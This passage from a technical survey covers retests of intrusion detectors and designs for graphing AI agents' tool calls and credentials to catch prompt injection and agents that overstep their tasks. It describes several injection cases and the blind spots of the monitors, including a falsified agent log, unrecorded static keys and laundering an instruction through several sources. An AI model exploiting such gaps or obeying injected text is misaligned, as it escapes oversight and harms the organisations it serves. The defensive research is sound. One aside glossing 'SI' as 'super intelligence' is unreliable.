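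Moon and colleagues also found that the code for four detectors (Orthrus, Velox, ThreaTrace and MAGIC) used the labels of the test attacks to choose a threshold or a version of the model. Defenders can't do this because they don't have labels for future attacks. To measure the effect, Moon and colleagues trained Orthrus and Velox 40 times on each of two datasets and saved seven versions of the model during each run. They then compared reporting the version that did best on the test with always reporting the last one.

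The measure was attack detection precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a detector finds part of every attack while raising few false alarms. Always using the last version lowered the average by between 0.16 and 0.33. Velox's average on the THEIA dataset fell from 0.755 to 0.423. Despite the lower scores, Orthrus still led on Cadets and Velox still led on THEIA.

Velox comes from *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, which retested eight leading provenance detectors and concluded that they were not practical to deploy. Velox matched or beat more complex detectors on many DARPA datasets, apparently without learning anything from the structure of the graph. Moon and colleagues have since found a bug in the released code that gave the model information about how many connections each node had. With the bug fixed, one version of Velox was still competitive on Cadets, so simple models can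 do well. However, the original results are now weaker evidence that graph structure doesn't matter.

Guerra and colleagues tested an even simpler method, an allowlist that flags any process whose program name or file path did not appear in the training data. They compared it with four learned detectors, including their own, Theseus, and set each learned detector's threshold at the highest score it gave to benign validation data. The table gives F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only when a detector flags most of the malicious processes and few benign ones.

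| Dataset | Allowlist | Best learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 0.021 | 0.007 (Velox) |
| FiveDirections | 0.006 | 0.000 (all four) |
| Trace | 0.107 | 0.008 (Theseus) |
| THEIA | 0.273 | 0.251 (Theseus) |

The allowlist has the best score in every row, though most of its scores are also poor. It would miss the payroll break-in, because PowerShell is a familiar program. On THEIA, much of the result is due to the threshold. Lowering Theseus's threshold to 60% of its original value raised its F1 from 0.251 to 0.623, with a false positive rate of only 0.03%. But Guerra and colleagues knew 60% was a good choice only because they had the test labels.

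### The July 2026 retest

The most thorough check on lateral movement detectors is *On fair and realistic performance evaluations for graph-based lateral movement detectors*, which Larroche published in July 2026. Larroche first compared how researchers had prepared the Los Alamos data for six detectors, and found that each team had tested on a different part of it. Several had also made the task easier:

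- Bowman and colleagues trained their detector on the 40 days without red-team activity, many of which came after the attacks in the test.
- The developers of Euler and Argus kept only logins that used NTLM, an older Windows login protocol. All the labelled attacks happened to use it, but real intruders can use others.
- The developers of Pikachu removed many randomly chosen users whom the red team had not compromised. A defender could not do this without already knowing which accounts were safe.

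Euler and Argus also merge logins between the same two machines within a time window into a single edge, so changing the window's length changes the number of benign and malicious items in the test. Larroche tested different windows and scored each one both by edge and by individual login. Average precision often followed different trends under the two scoring methods, so some of the apparent benefit of a particular window came from the change in the test data.

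OpTC also had a labelling problem. The Pikachu and Euler teams had labelled all traffic from a compromised machine as malicious, about 25,000 connections, many of which were legitimate. Another team had traced connections from known malicious processes and found 563 malicious connections, only 15 of which were lateral movement. That method misses attacks in which a built-in Windows service makes the connection for the intruder. Larroche combined tracing with a manual search of the logs and found 1,359 malicious connections, including 249 that were lateral movement.

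Larroche then retested Pikachu, Euler and Argus, running each ten times with the best settings from its original paper. The Los Alamos test included every remote login after the first 41 hours, which served only as training data. The OpTC test used only traffic between internal machines on the three attack days.

Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, so unlike AUC-ROC, it reflects the base rate. The OpTC rows count all malicious connections, including network scanning.

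| Dataset | Detector | AUC-ROC, original | AUC-ROC, retest | Average precision, original | Average precision, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Pikachu | 0.94 | 0.78 | Not reported | 0.00% |
| Los Alamos | Euler | 0.99 | 0.98 | 5.23% | 0.02% |
| Los Alamos | Argus | 1.00 | 0.98 | 32.27% | 0.09% |
| OpTC | Pikachu | 0.99 | 0.86 | Not reported | 0.52% |
| OpTC | Euler | 0.89 | 0.84 | 8.8% | 0.51% |
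| OpTC | Argus | 1.00 | 0.80 | 80.74% | 3.36% |

Euler's results on the Los Alamos data show the base-rate problem. When the test included the benign logins that Euler's developers had filtered out, its average precision fell by a factor of more than 200. Its AUC-ROC barely changed, so it was still almost as good at ranking a malicious login above a benign one.

The detectors did even worse on OpTC when Larroche counted only lateral movement. Pikachu scored an AUC-ROC of 0.51, Euler 0.53 and Argus 0.43. Guessing would score 0.5. None of the detectors had an average precision above 0.01%. Most of their success on this dataset had come from noisier activity that is easier to detect.

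Some of the earlier claims held up. Argus still came first on the Los Alamos data, followed by Euler and then Pikachu, though Argus led by less than its developers had reported. On OpTC, Argus fell from first to last in AUC-ROC, but it kept its lead in average precision when the test counted all malicious connections. Argus therefore still beat Euler on average precision on both datasets, although the scores fell sharply.

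Replicating a result doesn't show that the original test was realistic. Bouček and Husák reproduced Pikachu's Los Alamos results to within about a percentage point, but they also copied its removal of benign users. When they tried to replicate Jbeil, however, its precision on the Los Alamos data fell from a reported 0.99 to 0.00025, or one correct alert in 4,000.

Larroche did not retest UltraLMD++. Its AUC-ROC of 0.99 on OpTC comes from Larroche's own 2025 test, in which the data was prepared differently and Argus scored 0.93. Argus's score fell to 0.43 on lateral movement in the retest, which suggests that the figure for UltraLMD++ may also be much too high.

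## Recording an agent's tool and credential use as a graph

An agent can read a ticket, fetch a secret and change a production system without logging in to any machine. A login graph would show none of this, and a provenance graph would reduce most of it to one process making network connections. A detector needs an activity graph that includes the agent's tool calls, the credentials it used and the request it was working on to score the agent's paths. This information usually has to come from several logs.

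### Available records

The harness's log is the fullest record of an agent's activity. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists the events such a log can hold, including user requests, model outputs, tool calls and their results, memory reads and writes, and messages between agents. Other systems log parts of the same activity.

| Record | Contains | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Harness log | The user's request, and each tool call's arguments and result | What a tool or subprocess does once it starts |
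| Messages between agents | The calling agent, the called agent and the task | How the called agent carried out the task |
| Token issuance log | The account, its permissions and sometimes the agent | What the agent did with the token, and whether anyone copied it |
| Cloud and cluster audit logs | The account, action, object and time | The request and tool call behind the action |

How much a token log reveals depends on how the agent got its token. *AI Identity* points out that unmodified OAuth pushes developers towards either replaying the user's token or giving the agent a broad static key. A replayed token makes the agent's actions look like the user's. A static key may be years old, and then the issuance log has no entry related to the current task.

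*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that logs of messages between agents include the permissions used, the outcome, and identifiers for the overall workflow, the current task and the task that called it. The calling task's identifier is especially useful because it lets the graph builder connect two agents directly instead of guessing from timestamps.

Agents sometimes write part of their own log, which a hijacked agent could falsify. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that adds three independent recorders. One sits between the agent and its MCP tools, one logs every shell command, and one monitors the file system. After the session, a separate program compares the agent's account with the independent records and scores how well they agree. A detector should build its graph from the independent records and treat the agent's account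 as a supplement.

### Nodes and edges

The graph needs nodes for requests, agents, tool calls, credentials and resources. A resource is anything a tool call reads or changes, such as a ticket, a repository or a running service.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends keeping two structures apart. One records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other records where information came from and where it can go. A tool belongs in both. For example, an agent needs permission to read a mailbox, but the messages in it may contain instructions from an attacker. A single graph can keep the distinction if its edges have types:

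- **Delegation** edges run from a request to the agent that receives it, from one agent to another that it gives work to, and from an agent to its tool calls.
- **Authentication** edges run from a credential to every tool call that uses it.
- **Data flow** edges run from a resource to a call that reads it, from a call to a resource it changes, and from one call to a later call that uses its result.

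Each delegation edge between agents should also store the permissions that one agent passed to the other. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that a program can exchange one OAuth token for another with permissions that an intermediary in the chain never had. If K₁ is the set of permissions at one hop and K₂ is the set at the next, then K₂ should be a subset of K₁. A detector can check this without a baseline of benign behavior.

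An agent can acquire new credentials partway through a task. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) considers permitted calls that return a resource or identity whose authority was not yet in the graph. When a call returns a secret, the graph builder should therefore add a credential node and a data flow edge from the call to that node.

### Example: repairing a failed deployment

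Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failed deployment of an online shop's checkout service. Developers at this company can't change production systems themselves. Deployments run under a service account called deploy-bot, and the company allows the agent to use that account for the checkout service. For everything else, the agent uses a token the developer delegated to it.

The repair might leave these records, simplified here. The number of each row also identifies the tool call in it.

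| | Log | Record | Main edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harness | `14:00 request=R7 user=developer "Repair checkout, ticket 812"` | request → agent |
| 2 | Harness | `14:01 read_ticket 812 result="build 5531 failed"` | ticket → call 2 |
| 3 | Harness | `14:02 read_build_log 5531 result="memory limit too low in deploy.yaml"` | call 2 → call 3, build log → call 3 |
| 4 | Secret store | `14:04 read secret=deploy-bot-token account=developer` | call 4 → deploy-bot's token |
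| 5 | Code host | `14:06 push repo=checkout file=deploy.yaml commit=a91f account=developer` | call 3 → call 5, call 5 → repository |
| 6 | Cluster | `14:07 update service=checkout commit=a91f account=deploy-bot` | deploy-bot's token → call 6, call 5 → call 6, call 6 → checkout service |

The developer's token also has an authentication edge to each of calls 2 to 5.

The path from the developer to production goes through the request, the agent, call 4, deploy-bot's token and call 6, and ends at the checkout service. It has the same shape as the one in the payroll break-in, but the company allowed every step.

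The cluster's record of call 6 doesn't include the developer, the agent or request R7, but the graph builder can connect it to the harness's record of the same call because both contain commit a91f. The graph builder also has to recognise deploy-bot's token when the agent uses it three minutes after reading it. Storing the token in the log would make the log worth stealing, so the harness should instead record a keyed hash, a fingerprint that nobody can turn back into the token.

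The edge from call 3 to call 5 is the least certain. The build log contained the name `deploy.yaml` and the agent then changed that file, but no record proves that the log led to the change, because the decision took place inside the model.

### Separating influence from time order

The builder needs rules for deciding which earlier events probably affected each new one. Linking each event to everything before it would be cautious, since the model may have read all of it, but would recreate the dependency explosion that occurs with long-running programs such as browsers.

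Hossain and Haldar (2026), in *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant*, measured how far time order can mislead. They studied prompt injection and compared two distances between the malicious text and a later sensitive action, such as sending an email. Sequence distance is the number of steps between them in the log. Influence distance is the shortest path in a graph that keeps those steps and adds links under four rules:

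1. **State:** link a write to a stored item with a later read of the same item.
2. **Identifier:** link a result that returns an identifier, such as a transaction number, with a later call that uses it.
3. **Batch:** link tool calls that the model issued in one message to that message.
4. **Call and result:** link each tool call to its result.

All four rules are exact lookups in the log, so no language model has to judge what is relevant. If an agent saves a malicious instruction in a note at step 6 and reads the note at step 24, the two events are 18 steps apart in the sequence but one hop apart in the graph under the first rule.

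Hossain and Haldar ran 15 tasks with six attacks on four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. The 360 runs produced 454 pairs of malicious text and sensitive action. Influence distance was shorter in 96.9% of pairs, with a median difference of 9 hops. A call and its result are arguably one event, so they repeated the analysis without the fourth rule. Influence distance was still shorter in 91.0% of pairs, but the median difference fell to 3 hops.

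Even the lower figure partly reflects the test's design, since three of the six attacks relied on the agent saving a note and retrieving it later. In a separate set of banking tasks without such notes, influence distance was shorter than sequence distance in only 33.8% of 231 pairs. The banking runs were also much shorter, with a median sequence distance of 5 steps instead of 23, so there was less room for influence distance to be shorter.

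A short path doesn't mean that the malicious text affected the agent. Only one of the 180 attacks on Anthropic's models in the main test succeeded, yet influence distance was shorter in every pair from those models. Among the OpenAI pairs, the size of the difference did not significantly predict whether an attack succeeded after Hossain and Haldar controlled for sequence distance, type of attack and model. They therefore describe the paths as candidates rather than causes. A detector can use the rules to choose which paths to score, but it needs another way to compute the scores.

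They also replayed the OpenAI runs with a simple rule that blocked any sensitive action too close to untrusted text. With a limit of two or three hops, out of 201 attack actions, influence distance caught five that sequence distance missed, and it blocked no more of the 73 benign actions. That difference is too small to be statistically significant. With a limit of eight hops, it caught 48 more attack actions but also blocked 15 more benign ones, a fifth of all the benign actions.

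The identifier rule works only if the log already records which earlier results each call drew on. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, try to recover the links from ordinary logs that lack this information. Their prototype works in four steps:

1. It creates one set of nodes for tool calls and another for artifacts, such as files and returned values.
2. It collects identifying strings for each artifact, such as a filename, web address or storage number. If a later call's arguments contain one of these strings, it links the artifact to that call.
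3. It lists weaker matches, such as a shared search term or column name, as candidates.
4. It gives the draft graph and the candidates to a language model, which proposes changes. It rejects any change that refers to a missing node, puts an effect before its cause or breaks the graph's structure.

In the deployment example, the second step would link the build log to the push because both contain `deploy.yaml`. It would also link every other earlier result that mentioned the file to the push, whether or not the agent used that result.

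AgentTrails distinguishes exact matches, weaker matches and the language model's changes, so a detector could weight them differently. That would be wise, because the model reads text that an attacker may have written. The accuracy of the links is also unknown. Wu and colleagues have labelled 234 links in 10 runs by hand and call the early results promising, but they have not finished their full evaluation. They designed the tool for debugging and reusing agents' work, not for detecting intrusions.

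An agent rarely does the same task in exactly the same order twice, so a detector that counted identical paths would treat almost every run as new. AgentTrails groups similar calls from different runs by their tools, inputs, outputs and position in the graph, then counts how many runs support each link. These counts could be useful for scoring because they resemble a benign baseline, though nobody has yet shown that they work as one.

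### Denied and failed calls

Hopper's data left out failed logins. Leaving out an agent's failed calls would probably lose more information, because an agent uses the error to decide what to try next.

Suppose the repair agent tries to update the checkout service with the developer's token at 14:03, and the cluster rejects the request. A minute later, the agent reads deploy-bot's token. An analyst needs the record of the refusal to see that the agent went looking for a stronger credential after being blocked, because otherwise reading the token looks like a planned step in the repair. The company allows this particular workaround, but an agent that oversteps its task may leave the same sequence of events.

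A refusal can also leak information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a hidden instruction that makes an agent try to read the file where Linux stores password hashes. A security policy blocks the call, but the error is "permission denied" instead of "file not found", so the agent learns that the file exists. It then emails this fact to the attacker. The email contains nothing from the file, so no data flow edge connects it to the blocked call. An attacker could repeat this with many files to map what a system protects.

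Chinaei's prototype, ARM, adds a node for each denied call and an edge from it to the next call the agent makes. ARM blocked three test attacks, including the email, that a simpler version without the graph missed. Chinaei chose each attack to isolate a feature that the simpler version lacked, so the results are little evidence of how ARM would perform in ordinary work.

False alarms could be a serious problem. As Chinaei describes the rule, ARM blocks a call if a path leads to it from a denial, so it would block even a harmless call that came next. That block is itself a denial, so ARM could then block the following call too. Chinaei accepts that the rule flags too much and suggests limiting it by time or by graph structure. A path detector could avoid the problem by recording the edge as evidence that raises the score.

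### Translating Hopper's specification

Both properties in Hopper's specification have a natural equivalent for agents.

| Hopper | Agent graph |
|---|---|
| Causal user | Originating principal, on whose behalf the agent is working |
| Login with credentials that don't belong to the causal user | Tool call with a credential outside the delegation |
| Machine that the causal user can't access | Resource that the originating principal could not reach |

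The originating principal is easier to find than Hopper's causal user, because the harness usually records who made the request. However, a scheduled task may have no user behind it, and several people may share one agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that chains of delegation can branch and merge. The graph should therefore record an originating principal for each tool call, not for each agent.

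Prompt injection doesn't change the originating principal. If hidden text in ticket 812 hijacks the repair agent, the agent still acts with the developer's authority. Only the data flow edge from the ticket links the agent's actions to the attacker.

Credential switches need more adjustment, because agents switch credentials by design. The repair involves a switch, and so does any call through a remote MCP server that presents its own credential to another service. Most of the servers that Zhou and colleagues tested did this. Hopper's original rule would count all of these switches. Counting only switches to credentials outside the delegation avoids this, but someone has to write down what the delegation covers. For the repair, it might permit deploy-bot's token for the checkout service until ticket 812 closes.

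Permission to read a secret can't replace that record, because the secret store may also let the agent read 20 other tokens that have nothing to do with the repair. But a request such as "repair the deployment" doesn't specify every credential the agent will need. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask for ways to set minimum permissions for an agent whose actions aren't fully predictable, but they don't propose one.

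The credential rule will also miss some misuse. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of a token that lets an agent read documents and send email. The token doesn't prevent the agent from emailing a confidential document to an outsider, and doing so involves no credential switch.

To check for new access, a detector could look up permissions directly, whereas Hopper had to infer them from 30 days of logins. But the approved repair would also count as new access, because the developer has no permission to change production. The detector would therefore have to count what the principal may do through approved services as well as directly. The agent could also reveal restricted data in its results. If a service account can read every customer's record, the agent could summarise those records for a developer who can't open them. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of data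 that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the result.

With these changes, the approved repair has neither property. If the agent also reads a database administrator's token from the secret store and opens the customer database to test its fix, the path has both. The token is outside the delegation, and the developer has no approved route to the database.

The translation loses some of Hopper's robustness, because both tests now depend heavily on the record of what the company has approved. If someone writes there that the agent may use "any credential needed for the repair", both tests could fail at once.

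### Shared accounts, containers and stores

Suppose three agents are using deploy-bot when one of them updates the checkout service. The cluster's log names only deploy-bot, so the update has three possible origins, much like an unclear path in Hopper. In the deployment example, the commit number shows which agent made the update, but many actions carry no such identifier. Giving each agent its own token for each request would prevent this ambiguity. That would be a considerable change for the many respondents in Baron's survey whose agents appear under shared service accounts.

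Containers cause a different failure. An agent may run in a container that exists for three minutes, after which another container takes over its network address. Nobody logs in to the container beforehand, so a search for earlier logins would find nothing. Hopper would start the path at the container and treat the service account as the causal user, so the path would omit the developer. The graph builder needs a record of which request started each container and when the container started and stopped. It should also identify resources by role, such as "checkout service", because otherwise every new container would count as a resource that the principal had never reached.

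Agents can also pass credentials to each other without exchanging a message. The repair agent might save deploy-bot's token in a shared notes file, and an agent working for someone in marketing might read it two hours later. No delegation edge connects the two agents, but the state rule would still link them if the store logs reads and writes of individual items. But if all the notes are in one file, every reader becomes linked to every earlier writer.

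The keyed hash identifies the token wherever it appears, so the detector can compare the request under which an agent obtained a credential with the request under which an agent later used it. If the two requests differ and no delegation edge connects them, the detector should give the path a higher score. The comparison fails if the first agent encodes or splits the token before saving it and the tool that uses it runs where the harness can't observe it.

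### Standards for delegation records

Many of these gaps would close if every credential carried a reliable record of who had delegated what to whom. OAuth's token-exchange standard lets a token list earlier agents as well as the current one. But *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that those earlier entries are informational only, and that the standard doesn't define how to preserve or check the chain.

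This matters whenever agents give work to other agents. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that passes a developer's task to a ticketing agent, a handoff that requires several nested tokens. OAuth's designers did not have such chains in mind. *HDP* (2026) proposes a single token to which each agent adds an entry, so that a service can verify the whole history without contacting the server that issued the token. *Bounded Agents* stresses that recording a chain doesn't limit it. Even with a perfect record, each agent could pass on far more authority than the next one needs.

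The transaction token may be the most useful proposal for building graphs. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a short-lived token that accompanies a request through all the services inside one trust domain, a group of systems with common security controls. The token contains a unique transaction number and identifies the principal and the service that requested the token. If every service logs the number, analysts can find all the successful and failed steps of a request with one search.

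Each service has to pass the token on unchanged, so the token doesn't list the services in between, and the graph builder still has to work out their order from the logs. The principal's name isn't always independent evidence, because a program that starts a task by itself may choose a user and request a token on that user's behalf. The token service has to decide whether to allow that. Tokens should last only minutes, so a repair that takes all afternoon may need several, and the harness's request number connects them.

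*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds a field for the agent performing the action. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to record delegation across token types. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) defines a way to carry the user's identity when a request moves from one trust domain to another. However, the server that prepares the hand-over may add, remove or change details, so the two domains' records may not match exactly.

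| Document | What it would add to the graph | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | The user, the current agent and, optionally, earlier agents | Published standard |
| Schwenkschuster and colleagues | The user's identity across trust domains | Approved, awaiting final editing |
| Tulshibagwale and colleagues | One number for a whole transaction within a trust domain | Agreed by its working group, not yet submitted for approval |
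| Prasad and colleagues | The chain of agents, in six versions that differ in how much they disclose and whether anyone verifies it | Individual draft, expires 17 December |
| McGuinness | A consistent delegation record | Individual draft, expiry date 1 November |
| Raut | The agent's identity in a transaction token | Individual draft, expiry date 23 November |

NIST is further behind. In February 2026 it published a concept paper that lists delegation, logging and data-flow tracking as possible areas of work. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference session description, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* shows that by November NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, had published a summary of the comments and was still inviting more. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the US government's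 current term for AI.) The project will initially exclude external agents from untrusted sources, which would include an intruder's own agents.

None of these standards can force an overstepping agent to identify itself. If the agent finds an old static key in a file and uses it on a service that still accepts such keys, the call will carry no delegation record. That missing record could become useful evidence once all of a company's approved agents and scheduled jobs attach a transaction number to their calls, because a call under deploy-bot without one will then stand out.

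## Detectors built for agent workflows

Several detectors score the graphs or sequences of agents' tool calls. Most are built to catch prompt injection or failed tasks, so few check which credential a call used. Skynet and Agent-Sentry come closest to path scoring. Skynet compares a whole workflow with normal ones, while Agent-Sentry checks each action before it runs by tracing where its arguments came from.

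### How Skynet scores a workflow

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SKYNET*, published in September, describe a detector that learns only from benign workflows and so needs no examples of attacks. It works in six steps:

1. It builds a graph from the harness's records. Each node is a step, described by the agent's role, the type of action, the tool and whether the step succeeded. The edges show order, delegation, data flow and messages between agents.
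2. It makes altered copies of each training graph. Some changes are harmless, such as swapping two independent steps. Others break one rule that benign workflows normally follow.
3. It trains two neural networks, called encoders, to turn each graph into lists of numbers. One encoder represents meaning, using the descriptions of the steps. The other represents structure, such as how many connections each step has and how far it is from the start or end.
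4. It joins the two lists and sorts the training workflows into 150 clusters.
5. It scores a new workflow by its squared distance from the nearest cluster centre.
6. It raises an alert if the score exceeds a high quantile of the benign training scores.

The rules in step 2 are Skynet's invariants. The last column shows how each might fail in the checkout repair.

| Invariant | How Skynet breaks it | Example |
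|---|---|---|
| Agents keep to their roles | Gives a step to an agent with the wrong role | The agent that reads tickets updates production |
| Data comes from the expected source | Reroutes one input | The new memory limit comes from a comment on the ticket |
| Hand-offs are complete | Adds or deletes one hand-off | The update starts without the commit it depends on |
| Work stays within bounds | Extends a loop or a run of retries | The agent retries the same update 40 times |

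Each damaged copy breaks one rule by the smallest possible change. Random damage would be easy to recognise and would teach the encoders little about the border between normal and abnormal. For each workflow, training minimises

−log [ exp(a/τ) / (exp(a/τ) + Σ exp(b/τ)) ].

Here a is the similarity between the workflow and its harmless copy. Each b is the workflow's similarity to one of its damaged copies or to a harmless copy of another workflow, and τ is a constant. If there is only one b, for a damaged copy that is as similar to the workflow as the harmless one, the loss is −log ½, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the encoder learns to separate the damaged copy from the workflow. Skynet calculates this loss separately for each encoder and weights meaning at 0.6 and structure at 0.4.

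In the final score, structure counts for slightly more:

score = (distance in meaning)² + 1.2 × (distance in structure)².

If a workflow differs from one cluster centre by 2 in meaning and 3 in structure, its distance from that centre is 4 + 10.8 = 14.8. If it differs from the next centre by 5 and 1, that distance is 26.2. The score is the smaller distance, 14.8. A threshold at the 99th percentile would leave about 45 of the 4,494 training workflows above it.

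Skynet took 0.08 seconds on average to score a finished workflow. It can also rescore a workflow after every step, which took about 0.1 seconds at step 20, so it could raise an alert while the agent is still working.

The node descriptions don't include credentials. If an agent calls the same tool with an administrator's token instead of the user's, the graph and score stay the same unless the switch also changes the agent's role or the outcome of the call.

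### Skynet's results and the source of its data

Zhang and colleagues tested Skynet on three public collections of bad agent runs. Agent-SafetyBench and ATBench contain unsafe behaviour, much of it caused by attacks, and AgentErrorBench contains tasks that failed without any attacker. The table shows the share of bad runs that Skynet and two other detectors caught. F-GAE is a general-purpose anomaly detector for graphs, and Guardian monitors groups of agents.

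| Test set | Bad runs | Skynet | F-GAE | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 111 | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| AgentErrorBench | 200 | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| ATBench | 497 | 82.7% | 84.3% | 18.3% |
| **Benign workflows flagged** | | 0.89% | 2.14% | 0.18% |

Skynet flagged 5 of 562 benign workflows, a false positive rate of 0.89% per workflow. With so few alerts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2%. At 0.89%, a company whose agents handle 10,000 requests a day would get about 89 false alerts daily.

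The larger problem is that all the benign workflows, in both training and the test, come from a single collection called ETO, while all the bad ones come from other collections. ETO contains records of agents doing household tasks in a text game, running simulated science experiments and buying things in a mock online shop. A detector could therefore score well by recognising which collection a workflow belongs to, without detecting anything wrong with it.

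Zhang and colleagues argue that using independently released datasets avoids bias. As a precaution, they also removed raw text from the inputs to the rival graph detectors and adjusted for graph size. Tool names remained, though, and these may reveal which dataset a run came from. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) draws on a pool of 2,084 tools, many from public web services. A detector trained on household tasks could score a harmless ATBench run as highly unusual.

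ATBench could also be used to measure how often Skynet flags safe runs. It has 503 safe runs and 497 unsafe ones, which Li and colleagues built in pairs from the same scenarios. In the safe version, the risk is absent or the agent handles it correctly. Zhang and colleagues tested Skynet only on the unsafe runs, so the rate for safe runs is unknown.

Skynet's false positive rate would probably be far higher than 0.89%. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, to separate safe runs from unsafe ones. It could read each run in full and caught 87.1% of the unsafe runs, but its precision of 68.5% implies that it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. Skynet would have to flag a much smaller share of safe runs using only roles, tools, outcomes and connections.

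Skynet's perfect score on AgentErrorBench is also suspicious. It caught all 13 runs that failed because the model made something up, an error that is hard to recognise without reading the text. AgentErrorBench does share two environments with ETO, the household game and the shop, so the collections are not completely different. Skynet's results on ATBench also varied with the type of risk, from 100% for malicious tools to 74% for instructions hidden in retrieved content. This suggests that Skynet detects something besides the source of the data, but the test can't show how much.

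Another experiment removed Skynet's components one at a time. Replacing the 150 clusters with a single centre reduced detection from 94.8% to 65.6%, which is good evidence that normal agent work comes in many distinct forms. The value of the other components is less clear. Detection fell by 4.2 percentage points without the structural encoder and by 4.1 without the damaged copies, but the complete system's score varied by more than that on the same data, from 89.4% in the main experiment to 94.8% in this one.

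### Agent-Sentry: tracing where arguments came from

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against prompt injection, first released in March. The system divides an agent's tools into three groups. Action tools change something, for example by sending an email. Trusted retrieval tools read data that the organisation controls, such as a contact list. Untrusted retrieval tools read content that outsiders can write, such as incoming email.

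Agent-Sentry builds a provenance graph whose nodes are the user's request and the agent's tool calls. For each argument in a call, an edge runs to that call from the source of the argument's value. If an agent reads an emailed invoice and pays it, an edge labelled "recipient" runs from the call that read the email to the payment call.

Agent-Sentry also measures a value's untrusted hop depth, which is the number of untrusted retrievals in a row that fed it. A value from the user's request or a trusted tool has a depth of 0. A value from an untrusted retrieval has a depth of 1 plus the greatest depth among that retrieval's own arguments. Sequeira and colleagues treat a depth of 2 or more as a sign that an attacker has passed an instruction through several sources to disguise its origin.

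The approved checkout repair would show the same sign if the company treated tickets and build logs as untrusted. The user supplies the ticket number, the ticket contains the build number, and the build log contains the name of the file to change, so the file name in the push has a depth of 2. Agent-Sentry wouldn't necessarily block the push, because depth is only one of the 17 features it uses.

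It checks each proposed action in up to three layers:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that the action is malicious from the 17 features, which describe the preceding calls and the sources of the arguments. It allows the action below 0.33, blocks it from 0.66 upwards and passes anything in between to the next layer.
2. An allowlist contains values that earlier benign runs used for sensitive arguments, such as recipients and account numbers. If the values are familiar or their sources check out, Agent-Sentry allows the action.
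3. A language model compares any remaining action with the user's request and short excerpts of the untrusted content, then allows or blocks it.

Unlike Skynet, the classifier learns from labelled attacks as well as benign runs. Sequeira and colleagues also tested a version that replaces the classifier with combinations of 11 hand-written checks. They used their own benchmark, which has 3,299 benign runs and 2,081 successful attacks, and the original tasks from two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. In the table, "legitimate" is the share of benign runs that Agent-Sentry blocked, averaged over seven agents.

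| Test | Classifier: legitimate | Classifier: attacks | Rules: legitimate | Rules: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own benchmark, held-out runs | 3.6% | 96.8% | 10.7% | 95.3% |
| Public tasks, after training on own benchmark | 35.6% | 90.9% | 20.9% | 95.0% |
| Public tasks, after training on other public tasks | 30.9% | 91.2% | 12.9% | 93.2% |
| Public tasks, after fitting to the test runs themselves | Not tested | Not tested | 4.9% | 94.3% |

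Sequeira and colleagues report the last row in the paper's summary and justify it as a fair comparison with rival systems whose written policies also cover every task in advance. But that row is a poor guide to how the system handles new tasks. The second row is a better guide, and it shows the system blocking between a fifth and a third of legitimate work.

They attribute part of the drop to how people phrase requests. The public tasks include prompts such as "read 'payments.txt' and pay the bill", where the recipient and the amount both come from an untrusted file. In their own benchmark, users more often name at least one of these details. They consider this more realistic, but people also delegate whole tasks to agents, and an agent that has to stop whenever a detail comes from a file would be much less useful. The public set also has only 126 benign runs, so the percentages are uncertain.

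The graph's main benefits may be speed and resistance to manipulation. Used alone with a carefully tuned prompt, the third layer's language model blocked 95.4% of attacks. It also blocked only 2.0% of legitimate runs, fewer than the full system did. But with an untuned prompt, it blocked 75.5% of attacks and 18.0% of legitimate runs. Using the model alone also added 2.4 seconds to an average run, compared with 0.07 seconds for the full system, which called the model on only 3.1% of actions. Fewer calls also give an attacker fewer chances to mislead the model.

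Agent-Sentry relies on the agent to report the source of each argument. It checks some of these reports, for example by searching earlier untrusted content for the same value, but Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that these checks reduce this reliance without eliminating it.

### Learned sequences and known attack paths

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses less information. It needs only the order of an agent's tool calls and each call's input and output, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can record. It learns which short sequences of tools appear in normal runs, then uses a language model to write rules summarising when each sequence makes sense. For a clinic's agent, one rule might be that knee or arm pain leads to an orthopaedic referral. A new run triggers an alert if it contains an unfamiliar sequence or breaks a rule, so there is no score to adjust.

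The TraceAegis paper reports tests on two simulated agents, one for a clinic and one for company purchasing. With the DeepSeek-V3 model, TraceAegis caught 96.3% of abnormal runs at the clinic and 93.3% in purchasing. The paper gives no false positive rates, but its precision and accuracy figures imply that TraceAegis flagged about 3% of benign clinic runs and 7% of benign purchasing runs.

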